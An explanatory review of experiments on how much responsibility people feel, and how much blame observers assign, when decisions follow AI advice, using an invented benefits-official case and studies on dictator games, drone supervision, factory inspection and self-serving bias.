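# Blame people assign themselves and others for following AI advice

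## The question and how experiments measure responsibility and blame

People whose decisions affect others increasingly act on recommendations from software. A judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail, and a lawyer asks a chatbot for help with a filing. When a bad recommendation leads to harm, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. Courts have already fined lawyers between $1,000 and $15,000 for relying on AI-generated advice (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*). Philosophers have argued for over a decade about a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a self-learning machine does because nobody fully controls or foresees it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) points out that this debate has mostly concerned what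 people ought to think, with much less attention to what they do think. Experiments can measure how responsible people feel after following a machine's advice and how harshly others judge them.

In an invented case, a benefits official receives a list of 400 people whose payments an AI system recommends stopping. The list is AI advice, a recommendation from a machine that a person is free to accept or reject. The official could strike out names or send the list back, but she signs it. Some weeks later it turns out that 30 of the 400 qualified for their payments all along and have gone without rent money in the meantime.

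The arrangement invites a worry about something larger than 30 errors, namely that officials who have a machine to point to will stop saying no. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People who follow harmful AI advice feel less responsible for the harm.
2. Observers, meaning people who judge the decision afterwards without having taken part in it, blame them less.
3. Officials expect this leniency.
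4. Felt responsibility and expected blame are part of what makes officials refuse harmful acts.

If all four hold, AI advice weakens the pressure to refuse. Refusal here means openly declining to carry out or approve an action, as when the official returns the list unsigned and gives her reasons.

This reasoning contains two arguments. One depends on the official's conscience and needs only premises 1 and 4. The other depends on her fear of what people will think, and for that one premise 3 matters more than premise 2. Expecting a scandal restrains her even if observers would in fact go easy on her, and she loses that restraint if she wrongly expects leniency. So a finding about observers bears on the conclusion only through what officials come to believe about observers.

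### Six quantities that can move separately

Lima and colleagues distinguish eight senses of "responsible", including having a task, having the authority or the skill to do it, owing a justification, causing an outcome and owing compensation. Six terms are enough for the benefits case.

*Causal responsibility* is how much a person's choice contributed to the outcome, regardless of whether she deserves criticism. Suppose an official signs a list affecting 30 claimants without reading it carefully, but a deputy would have signed the same list an hour later if the official had called in sick. The official's signature made less difference to the claimants than it would have without the deputy, but an observer may think just as badly of her because she was no more careful.

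*Felt responsibility* is how responsible decision-makers say they are for their own decision. The decision-maker is whoever receives the advice and takes or approves the action. Two officials could sign identical lists, and one could feel deeply responsible while the other says that the system flagged those people. A newspaper reader who knows only about the signatures has no reason to judge the two differently.

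*Blame* is an observer's judgement that someone deserves criticism for a harm. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes it from anger, which people can feel about the weather, and from the judgement that an act was wrong, which people often make without giving reasons. Someone who blames a particular person is expected to justify it by what she knew and what she could have prevented. If the newspaper also reported that one claimant's file contained a hospital letter, readers would probably blame the official more, even though her contribution to the harm would be the same. Her own feelings might not change either, because she already knew about the letter.

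*Punishment* is a loss that somebody actually imposes on the decision-maker, such as a month's pay. A staff agreement that forbids such deductions prevents the punishment but does not reduce the blame.

*Liability* is a legal finding that someone must answer for a harm, or a mock juror's judgement that they must. People can be liable even if they did nothing wrong. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the example of a food-plant manager who follows every safety precaution and is still legally responsible for tainted meat. A statute could likewise hold an official liable for a benefits list they signed, and nobody would need to think worse of the official for it.

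*Expected blame* is the blame a decision-maker foresees before choosing, and a rumour can raise it. If the official hears that the press has harshly criticised a colleague over a similar list, she expects more blame even though no one on her own list has lost a payment yet.

Researchers differ in how strictly they separate responsibility from blame. In *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, Albrecht, Korac and colleagues (2025) treat deciding who is responsible as a first step and assigning blame, credit and sanctions as a later one. They cite warnings against using the word "blame" in a question about responsibility. They also distinguish responsibility that comes from doing the work from responsibility that comes with an office. In their case, a municipal unit runs the street cleaning and the mayor has a duty to oversee it. The benefits official's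 superior is in the mayor's position and may have to answer for the list despite never having seen it.

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) averaged five items into one index: legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent error, and responsibility for confirming a recommendation. They acknowledge that these judgements are related but not equivalent. A fall in the index could come from any of the five items, so it is weaker evidence about blame than a fall on a direct blame question would be.

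### Why control, intention and foresight matter

The usual explanation for why AI advice might change blame comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain events and each other's behaviour. Fritz Heider, whose 1958 work is one of its starting points, described levels of responsibility that Alicke summarises as association (the official was merely connected with the harm), commission (she did it), foreseeability (she could have seen it coming), intentionality (she meant it) and mitigating circumstances (something excused her). The AI system does not change the fact that she signed. It may change whether she could have foreseen the harm, because errors are hard to see in a tidy list, and whether she had an excuse.

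Bernard Weiner, who developed the theory further, emphasizes control. In *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, Weiner (2018) writes that people typically don't infer blame when the cause of a failure was outside someone's control. He adds that it matters whose control is meant. A student whose noisy roommates ruin his grade couldn't control the cause, but the roommates could. The errors in the benefits list seem similar if the official had no means of checking them, since she couldn't control them but the people who built the system perhaps could. If the case files were in the next room, she had control too.

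Malle and colleagues arrange these considerations as a path. An observer notices that something has violated a norm, then looks for a person who caused it, then asks whether that person acted intentionally. If she did, the observer weighs her reasons, and blames her little if they justify the act and heavily if they don't. If she didn't, the observer asks whether she should have prevented the harm and whether she could have.

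The distinction between intentional and unintentional harm is a real problem for the four-premise argument. An official who signs a list with hidden errors causes harm unintentionally, while one who signs knowing that the list will strip people of lawful payments does so intentionally. "The AI recommended it" is a fairly good answer to "could you have known?" but a poor one to "why did you do it?" Most of the experiments concern mistaken advice, where people can still say they couldn't have known. The argument's conclusion about refusal mainly concerns officials who can see the harm coming, so even a large drop in blame for honest mistakes might not carry over to them.

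Observers may also judge less systematically than either model suggests. Alicke argues that people react almost immediately to a harm and to those involved in it, and that a negative reaction leads them to exaggerate how much control the person had. A reader who already resents benefits offices may decide that the official had plenty of control, whatever the software did.

Leib and colleagues apply the theory to advice. Advice to do harm looks like outside influence, so the act should seem less fully the person's own and draw less punishment than the same act without advice. Causing harm against good advice should draw more punishment. They also derive a prediction that is in tension with premise 2. People tend to attribute less intent to machines than to humans, so they should assign a machine adviser less of the responsibility and judge someone who followed a machine more harshly than someone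 who followed a colleague. The two predictions can both be true, because the first compares advice with no advice and the second compares a machine adviser with a human one.

### Three kinds of experiment

In a vignette experiment, people read one of several versions of a short story, assigned at random, and rate how much blame those in it deserve. In the benefits case, half the readers might learn that an AI system prepared the list and the other half that a caseworker did. The rest of the story is identical, so a difference in average blame must come from the changed words or from chance, and a large sample makes chance differences small. The method costs little, suits large samples of the public, and lets researchers describe harms that no ethics board would let them cause.

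The weakness of vignette experiments is that readers judge a made-up character with nothing at stake themselves, and the text may partly suggest the answer. In Liu and Li's study, readers saw one of three versions of a completed legal decision. The AI's role ranged from only searching and organising documents to doing most of the analysis while a human looked for obvious procedural errors. Liu and Li warn that when readers rated how much control the human had, the ratings may partly have repeated what the story had told them. The versions also changed the AI's role, the human's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so a difference between versions can't be attributed to any one of these.

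A game with real money addresses the objection that questionnaire answers cost respondents nothing. Leib and colleagues ran theirs in three stages. They first collected advice texts from humans and from an AI. Other participants then read one of these texts, or none, and behaved selfishly or generously. In the last stage, evaluators could punish those real decision-makers, but only by giving up some of their own money. Someone who says on a questionnaire that the official deserves punishment may reconsider if it costs a euro, so paying to punish provides evidence that a rating can't. Costly punishment is also less open to people giving the answer that makes them look good. However, the game differs from public office. Strangers dividing small sums have no statutory duty and no career to lose, and selfishness with money is a different offence from carelessness with a list.

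In laboratory tasks with a working system, researchers study the decision-maker. A program gives participants recommendations, some of which are wrong, and participants decide in each case whether to follow them. Researchers can then ask how responsible participants feel for an outcome they brought about, which measures felt responsibility much better than asking them to imagine it. They can also record how long participants looked, whether they opened the evidence, and how often they overruled the program. But the harm is usually mild or pretend, and researchers learn nothing about blame by others unless somebody else is there to judge.

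Researchers can ask participants how much blame they expect in all three designs, provided they ask before the choice or at least before the outcome is known. Whom they ask matters more than which design they use, because premise 3 is about officials, and members of the public who imagine being officials are a substitute for them.

### Dividing blame and rating it

The type of scale a questionnaire uses can by itself make premise 2 appear true. On a shared scale, such as one where readers divide 100 points among everyone involved, giving more responsibility to one party leaves less for the others. On separate scales, readers judge each party alone, so total blame can rise.

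Suppose a reader thinks the official deserves 70 out of 100 and her agency 30. Then the reader learns that an AI system drew up the list, and thinks the system deserves 40. The reader's opinion of the official and the agency has not moved at all. These invented numbers come out as follows:

| | Official | Agency | AI system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scales, no AI | 70 | 30 | – | 100 |
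| Separate scales, with AI | 70 | 30 | 40 | 140 |
| Shared scale, no AI | 70 | 30 | – | 100 |
| Shared scale, with AI | 50 | 21 | 29 | 100 |

The last row rescales the second row to a total of 100 points, so the official's 70 out of 140 becomes 50 per cent. The reader blames her as much as before, but on the shared scale her blame seems to have dropped by 20 points, and a careless researcher would conclude that AI shields officials. When the total is fixed, any blame assigned to the AI system must come from someone else's share.

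A shared scale is useful, for instance, when a fixed sum of compensation must come from several parties. For premise 2 it is nearly useless on its own, and a drop on separate scales is far better evidence. Liu and Li used separate indices for the human and the AI, and *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports separate blame ratings for an AI system, its developer and its user. Separate scales allow the official's rating to stay the same, but they don't guarantee that readers ignore the other parties.

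### Less than what?

Premises 1 and 2 both use the word "less", so testing them requires a comparison. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that observers rate the official's blame on a separate scale. They give her 70 points when she drew up the list alone, 50 when a caseworker prepared it for her, 60 when an AI system did, and 20 when software stops the payments by itself and she only runs the office. AI advice would then lower her blame by 10 points compared with deciding alone, but raise it by 10 compared with having a human adviser and by 40 compared with full automation.

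Each baseline fits a different practical choice. Comparing AI-advised decisions with decisions made alone shows the effect of getting advice, but not whether it matters that the advice came from a machine. Comparing them with full automation is useful to a government deciding whether to keep requiring human approval. That comparison is little help in studying what happens when officials refuse advice, because full automation leaves them nothing to refuse.

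For most officials, an AI adviser should be compared with a human adviser. In a large agency, caseworkers open the 400 files and send a written recommendation to a senior official, who signs it or doesn't. She could always say that her staff had advised it. An AI system typically takes over the caseworkers' part, so a useful experiment keeps the list identical, with the same 30 errors, and changes only who drew it up. If observers blame her equally in both versions, the AI has reduced her blame no more than ordinary delegation already did, even if both ratings are well below the rating for deciding alone. In a small office where the official used to read every file herself, the AI is her first adviser, so deciding alone is the right baseline.

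## How responsible people feel after acting on AI advice

Whether people feel less responsible after following AI advice depends heavily on whom they are compared with. In an experiment in Jena, Germany, people who shared a decision with a computer felt clearly less responsible than people who decided alone, but about as responsible as people who shared it with another person.

### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

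Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, adapted the dictator game, a standard experiment in which one player splits a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Their deciders had two options. The fair one paid everyone €10. The selfish one paid each decider €12 and left the recipient with €2. Some participants decided alone. Others decided together with a second person, and then the selfish split went through only if both chose it:

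| Your choice | Partner chooses selfish | Partner chooses fair |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Deciders €12 each, recipient €2 | €10 each |
| Fair | €10 each | €10 each |

In another version, a computer chose for the second person, who still collected the winnings. Participants knew that the computer picked the selfish option as often as human deciders had in an earlier session. This kept the money and the odds the same and changed only whether a person or a computer decided.

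Kirchkamp and Strobel (working paper, 2018) recruited 399 people, mostly students, with about 60 active deciders in each version. After choosing, but before learning the outcome, deciders moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how responsible they would feel if the selfish split went through. They rated their partner's responsibility on a separate slider.

People with a human partner rated their own responsibility 14 points lower than people who decided alone, with a margin of error of about 6 points. People with a computer partner rated theirs another 2 points lower, or about 16 points below people who decided alone, but the 2-point difference is well within chance. Kirchkamp and Strobel's finding of "no treatment effect" on responsibility refers only to this comparison between computer and human partners. The data therefore support premise 1 for an official who used to decide alone, but not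 for one whose agency has replaced her caseworkers with software.

Expected guilt varied less between the groups. Compared with people who had a human partner, people who decided alone expected to feel 5 points guiltier, and people with a computer partner expected to feel 1 point guiltier. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the margins of error are around 11 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

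Anyone in this game could guarantee the fair outcome by choosing it, whatever their partner did, but people with a partner still felt less responsible for the selfish outcome. The benefits official is in a similar position if payments stop only when the system flags a claimant and she signs off. She can prevent the harm on her own, but may still feel only partly responsible for it.

Deciders rated the computer 15 points less responsible than a human partner, but they did not rate themselves more responsible. However, they felt 19 points more responsible for what the second person earned when a computer chose in that person's place, presumably because that person could no longer affect the outcome.

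The computer in this game was very unlike an adviser, because it recommended nothing and Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left out the unpredictability of a complex system. But participants knew exactly whom the selfish option would hurt and by how much, so the game is closer to knowingly signing a harmful list than an experiment with hidden errors would be.

### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues used real advice. They paid 367 people to write short texts urging a stranger either to be honest or to lie, then trained GPT-J, an open-source language model, on those texts to write its own. Two coders removed incoherent or unclear texts from both sources. Leib and Köbis later worked on the punishment game described in the previous section.

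Another 1,817 people then rolled a die in private and reported the result for money, from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. One group got no advice. The rest read a piece of advice first, some knowing whether a person or the AI had written it and others knowing only that either was equally likely. Nobody could check the rolls, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average is evidence of lying.

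| Advice (source not disclosed) | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI-written, be honest | 4.00 |
| Human-written, be honest | 3.92 |
| AI-written, lie | 4.59 |
| Human-written, lie | 4.58 |

People lied a little without encouragement, lied more when encouraged, and ignored advice to be honest. Telling them the advice came from an AI made no difference. When they were told, the average after AI-written advice to lie was 4.61.

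All participants who had read advice also rated how they would divide responsibility for their report, on a scale from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), with 50 as an equal split. Those who knew the source kept most of the responsibility on average, and they assigned about as much to an AI adviser (28) as to a human one (27). Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 37 points, so the average describes few participants well.

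This is weak evidence for premise 1. The scale measures shared responsibility, and people who had no adviser could not answer the question, so the results can't show whether advice made anyone feel less responsible than they would have felt without it. People also seem to have given the adviser some responsibility regardless of what it advised. When participants were not told the source, the average was 26 after AI-written advice to lie and 24 after AI-written advice to be honest, a difference well within chance. If participants had mainly been looking for an excuse, the gap would probably have been larger.

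The guilt question is more useful because the group without advice also answered it. On a scale from 0 to 100, average guilt was 8 without advice, 11 after advice to lie and 4 after advice to be honest. People advised to lie didn't feel less guilty overall, but they had also lied more, so they had more to feel guilty about.

Leib and colleagues ran four extra groups that bear slightly more on this question. In these groups, the human advisers earned more when the participant reported a higher number, and many of their texts, and of the AI texts modelled on them, encouraged lying. Reports rose above the no-advice average in all four groups (only marginally in one), while average guilt stayed between 7 and 10, no different from the group without advice. More lying without more guilt is what one would expect if advice eases the conscience. But because the rolls were private, nobody can compare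 the guilt of liars who had advice with that of liars who didn't, and average guilt was already so near the bottom of the scale that it had little room to fall.

In a regression that included participants' other attitudes, people who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not report higher rolls, but people who thought lying was common or easy to justify did. Participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so it is unclear whether their attitudes affected their reports or the reverse. Still, nothing here suggests that the people who lied most felt least responsible.

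### Taking options away

Felt responsibility changed much more in an experiment where the system restricted people's choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a delivery drone in ten short simulated flights. Near the end of each flight something went wrong, such as a low battery, strong wind or an obstacle ahead. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

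A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could click on six, four, two or one of the actions. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the system always left it available, so the group with one option could click only on the correct action.

In the last flight, every action led to a crash, even those the system had left available. For people with one option, the only permitted button had worked nine times in a row before it crashed the drone. The system had removed nothing for people with six options, so they had simply chosen an action that didn't work. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

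People with one option felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. Between two, four and six options, Faas and colleagues found no significant difference. They show the ratings for each group as box plots and print no averages, so the size of the drop in scale points is unclear. Their test statistic, H, gives another way to judge it. The test ranks all participants by their answers, and dividing H by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that the groups account for:

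| Rating after the last crash | H | Share of variation in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| My own responsibility | 98.87 | 36% |
| I caused it or could have prevented it | 58.58 | 21% |
| I could have foreseen it and understand it | 18.56 | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 11.35 | 4% |

A share of 36 per cent is large for a psychology experiment. People with one option seem to have felt less responsible mainly because they felt they couldn't have prevented the crash, and less because they didn't understand it. They did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible instead. Ratings of the developer did not differ between groups. The paper is inconsistent about ratings of the system. The abstract reports no change, but the results section reports a difference between the groups with one option and six.

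In the last flight, nobody could have saved the drone, so everyone's causal responsibility was the same. People with two or more options still felt more responsible, because as far as they could tell, a different click might have worked. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could offer "pseudo-choices" that change nothing but still leave the operator feeling responsible.

This result calls for caution because by the last flight the groups differed in more than their number of options. People with one option had crashed far less often, and people who had already lost several drones may have been more inclined to blame themselves for the next crash. The rating also came from a single question about a single crash. With fewer than 70 people per group, finding no difference between two and six options rules out a big effect but not a small one.

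*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports other measures from the same experiment. People with one option felt less autonomous than everyone else, and they found the task less meaningful than people with two or six options did. The gap in autonomy widened from the first flight to the last. An official who can click only one option may well feel less autonomous after a year of daily decisions than on her first day, though a 40-minute experiment can't confirm this.

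### Why a restriction is different from advice

Advice changes what a person knows or believes, while a restriction changes what she can do. Suppose an official is reviewing a benefits file that contains a hospital letter showing the claimant still qualifies. If the system only recommends stopping the payment, she may overlook the letter because the recommendation looks sound, but she can reject the recommendation once she sees the letter. If the system only lets her stop the payment, she can't act on the letter even if she finds it.

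Faas, Uth and colleagues connect this to two conditions that philosophers commonly set for moral responsibility: a person must have contributed to the outcome and understood enough about the situation. Bad advice mostly threatens her understanding. If she has no alternatives, her decision makes no difference to the outcome, however well she understands the case.

The drone experiment can't establish that losing options lowers felt responsibility while receiving advice doesn't, because its system ruled actions out rather than recommending one. Someone with two buttons left knew that four actions were supposedly unsafe, but still had to pick between the remaining two without help. A recommendation to stop a claimant's payment, by contrast, specifies the harmful act itself. A fair test would leave all six buttons working, highlight one as the system's recommendation, and compare the people who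 pressed it with people who had only that button.

A study of military cadets provides evidence that AI advice can make people feel less responsible even when they still make the decision. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, had cadets play drone operators on a battlefield and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. The cadets made these decisions without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI.

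That counts against the idea that people feel less responsible only when they lose options. It also fits the Jena result, where people who kept a veto felt less responsible than people who decided alone. The cadets felt less responsible with the conservative AI too, so they were probably not just using the AI as an excuse to attack. Salatino and colleagues also indirectly measured the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. This measure rose in the morally difficult situations, so people may feel more strongly that an act is their own than their responsibility ratings suggest. None of the three conditions included a human adviser, and a sergeant giving the same advice might have lowered the cadets' ratings just as much.

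Studies of persuasion have compared machines with human advisers, and mostly find them about equally effective. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and of civilians. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Wolff's doctoral thesis also found AI and human advice about equally persuasive in moral dilemmas.

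These changes of mind do not by themselves show a loss of responsibility. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study explained their answers partly by trust in their adviser, but also by outcomes, duties to protect and their own values. Someone who adopts an argument because she finds it convincing may feel that the new answer is entirely hers.

People can also hand a decision over to an AI. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone gave less than those who did not, and participants who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. They may have used the AI to shed responsibility, but because they chose whether to involve it, those who did may have differed from the others from the start. Handing over a decision is also less like taking advice than anything the cadets did.

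### An official who can only approve or return a file

Many officials have less freedom than someone who can take or ignore advice, but more than someone who can only press one button. Suppose the benefits official sees one file at a time, with the system's recommendation to stop the payment, and can click "approve" or "return". She can't edit the recommendation or write her own.

If returning a file keeps the payment going until a caseworker has read it, the official has two real options. The drone experiment suggests that she should feel about as responsible with two options as with more. The Jena and cadet results suggest that she may still feel less responsible than if she had decided without the system. In Jena, though, working with a human partner reduced people's sense of responsibility about as much, so an official who had always relied on caseworkers' recommendations should feel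 little less responsible when relying on the system's.

An official effectively has only one option if a returned file goes back to the same software and reappears the next morning with the same recommendation. Returning the file is then close to the drone supervisors' option of rejecting every action, which left the drone to crash. Supervisors with one available action rejected it in 22 of about 700 decisions, and the other groups rejected all of theirs even less often. The drone experiment suggests that the official would feel much less responsible for what happens to the claimant.

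It is harder to predict how responsible she would feel if she had to approve or return a list of 400 names as a whole. The best option would be to strike out the 30 people who still qualify, but the screen doesn't allow it. Returning the list protects those 30 but delays 370 correct decisions. In the drone experiment, the system removed bad options and kept the good one until the last flight, so the finding that two options are as good as six may not apply to a screen that removes the best option. She might feel less responsible because the screen left her only bad options, or just as responsible because she still chose between them.

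The drone experiment gives only limited support to the argument about refusal, because felt responsibility fell most where people had no effective way to say no. If an official can't stop a payment from ending, her weaker sense of responsibility isn't what prevents her from refusing. The argument holds only if her sense of responsibility falls even when pressing a return button would still have an effect. The evidence for that is the smaller reduction among people who shared a decision or took advice.

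People with no options left don't necessarily go along with the system either. *Give Me a Choice* describes a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main job had become entering data into an AI system and passing on its decisions to applicants. Some began manipulating the data to influence the result. They did this covertly, and anyone checking the records would have thought they agreed with the system, so it doesn't count as refusal in the sense used here.

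## Whether people judge themselves as others judge them

In the Jena and drone experiments, the people who made the decisions rated their own responsibility. If an official's manager or a newspaper reader sees the same decision differently, the official can't learn much about the blame she faces from how responsible she feels. Experiments that compare the two viewpoints mostly find that people rate their own responsibility lower than other people's. The two ratings still tend to move in the same direction, and an AI doesn't clearly widen the gap between them.

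### One person acts and another watches

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 pairs of engineering students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. In each pair, one student (the actor) decided whether to accept or reject each item. The other (the observer) sat behind the actor and could see the item, the advice, the actor's choice and the result.

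The items were rectangles on a screen, and 40 per cent of them were defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped so much that even an ideal judge would have been right only about 69 per cent of the time by eye. An automated aid showed a red square for items it classed as defective and a green one for the rest. Actors gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Each pair worked through 100 items with an aid that was right 69 per cent of the time, no better than an ideal judge working by eye, and another 100 with an aid that was right 87 per cent of the time.

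After each aid, both students separately rated three statements from 1 to 7: that the actor used the aid's signals, that the actor relied on them more than on their own ability, and that the actor could have done about as well without the aid. Douer and Meyer reversed the scores for the first two statements and averaged all three. The average measures causal responsibility, meaning how much the actor contributed to the decisions, rather than blame, and nothing in the task harmed anyone.

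### How much of a decision is the person's own

Douer and Meyer compared these opinions with a measure of the actor's actual contribution from Douer and Meyer (2018), *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. The measure is how hard a person's action is to predict for someone who knows what the machine recommended.

The measure comes from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a foregone conclusion has none. If a person takes action x with probability p(x), the uncertainty about the action, or its entropy, is

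H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The term H(X|Y) stands for the average uncertainty about the action X that remains once the recommendation Y is known, and H(X,Y) for the uncertainty about both together. The person's causal responsibility is then

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

The paper on pairs has a misprint here, subtracting H(X) instead of H(Y). The ratio is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action, and 1 if the action doesn't depend on the recommendation.

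Suppose the benefits official stops half of all the payments she reviews and continues the other half. She departs at random from 5 per cent of the system's recommendations, equally often in either direction. A colleague who tries to guess her decision without seeing the recommendation faces one full bit of uncertainty. A colleague who has seen it knows that she follows it 95 times in 100, which leaves

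0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Her score is therefore 0.29, even though she overrules only 5 per cent of recommendations. It would be 0.08 if she overruled 1 per cent and 0.47 if she overruled 10 per cent.

Her score of 0.29 does not measure her share of the blame. Her departures in this example are random, so they could all be accidental clicks, and they raise her score exactly as much as well-judged corrections would. An official who reads every file and agrees each time with an excellent system scores 0, and so does one who approves everything without reading it. Observers would presumably think much worse of the official who didn't read.

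The score also averages over many decisions and assumes that the official and the system keep behaving in the same way, so it doesn't measure responsibility for any one signature. Douer and Meyer contrast it with a model for single events, in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her action decisive. An official who alone controls a payment scores 1. If a deputy would have signed in her place, one change (the deputy refusing) is needed to make her signature decisive, so she scores 1/2.

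### Observers make less of the machine's quality

The inspectors' results, with the measure beside the ratings, were as follows:

| | Less accurate aid | Accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Human contribution under ideal use | 69% | 12% |
| Human contribution in actual behaviour | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of themselves (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors relied too little on the accurate aid. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an earlier experiment with the same task and no observers, in which people in this position would have done better to copy the accurate aid and ignore the rectangles.

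Averaged over both aids, actors and observers rated the actor's contribution almost the same, at about 3.5 and 3.7. But the aid's accuracy affected actors' ratings more, lowering them by 2.0 points when the aid was accurate, compared with 1.1 points for observers. At the end, both groups also rated which aid the actor had relied on more, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant far more reliance on the accurate one. Actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0.

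Douer and Meyer conclude that observers take too little account of what the machine can do. Their data support this well as a claim about the difference between the two aids. The actual human contribution was 32 percentage points lower with the good aid than with the poor one. When converted to a scale from 0 to 100, actors' ratings fell by 33 points and observers' by 18.

It's less clear that observers gave the actor too much responsibility. On the same stretched scale, observers put the actor's contribution with the accurate aid at 35 and actors put it at 25, so the observers were closer to the behavioural measure of 49. The conversion is crude, because a 4 on a scale of agreement needn't mean "half", but the experiment gives little reason to think the actors were right and the observers wrong. If the pattern carries over to a benefits office, the official will feel that she contributes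 less as the software improves, and people watching her will notice a smaller change.

These observers had also watched 200 decisions from about a metre away and seen the right answer after each one. Few people who judge an official know nearly as much about the software the official uses.

A small case study suggests how far apart the two views can be in a workplace. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) asked five employees of an Israeli cheese factory about a false alert. A sensor wrongly reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator starts the automatic cleaning, and 2,000 litres of milk go down the drain. The sensor's empty-container alerts are correct 99.975 per cent of the time. Obeying a false alert costs about 5,040 shekels on average in spoiled milk and detergent, while climbing up to check a container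 that turns out to be empty costs about 750 in lost production. Because false alerts are so rare, the cheapest policy is to obey every alert, even one the operator suspects is false. An operator who follows it has zero responsibility on the information measure.

The control-room operator among the five agreed that the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible, and a production worker took much the same view. Douer and colleagues see this as a bias similar to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character and overlook their situation.

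Five people are too few to establish a bias, and the managers had a decent argument. They thought the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who in the story had filled that container half an hour earlier. The cost calculation compares obeying the alert with climbing a ladder, and leaves out the option of asking the supervisor. An operator who adds nothing on average can still have skipped an easy precaution in a particular case, and the measure was not designed to detect that reason for blaming him.

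### Leniency towards oneself

*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) measured blame more directly, in three preregistered studies (with plans published before data collection) of 1,259 people in total. Participants read about someone who did something questionable with an AI involved. In the first two studies, that person was either the participant or a stranger. Participants then rated how bad or good the person should feel and how much blame or praise the person deserved, both from −50 to 50.

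In the first study, 391 people considered a self-driving Tesla that hit a pedestrian after its owner had chosen "Assertive" mode. Those who imagined themselves as the owner gave an average rating of −32.6, and those who read about an owner named "Alex" gave −36.0. People also rated the car's agency, such as its ability to sense its surroundings, slightly higher when they imagined the car as their own (3.9 against 3.5 out of 7).

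Both differences suggest that people excuse themselves, but the gap in judgement is small. Dong and Bocian's test for it appears to treat every rating as coming from a separate person, which makes the result look more reliable than it is. With fewer than 200 people in each group and ratings that vary by about 20 points, a gap of 3.4 is close to what chance could produce. Agency is also only a stand-in for responsibility. Dong and Bocian summarise their findings as people assigning more responsibility to the AI in their own case, but participants rated how capable the car seemed.

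Their second study is more convincing and closer to AI advice. Participants (587 this time) imagined that they or "Riley" had $10 to share with a stranger and had consulted Delphi, an AI that gives moral verdicts. Some read that the person then kept $8. Each of them judged that choice twice, once after Delphi had called such a split ethical and once after it had called it unethical:

| Keeping $8 of the $10 | Oneself | Riley |
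|---|---|---|
| Delphi called it ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Delphi called it unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

When Delphi approved, people judged themselves about 9 points less harshly than they judged Riley. When they had ignored Delphi's objection, they judged themselves about 5 points more harshly. So people favored themselves only when Delphi's approval gave them an excuse. An official who signs a list that a system has flagged as unlawful might feel worse about it than outsiders expect.

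The results in Riley's column are odd because people judged Riley more harshly for following a machine's approval than for defying its objection. Attribution theory predicts the opposite, as would common sense. Perhaps people resented someone who went looking for permission. Dong and Bocian don't discuss this result, and their third study doesn't repeat it.

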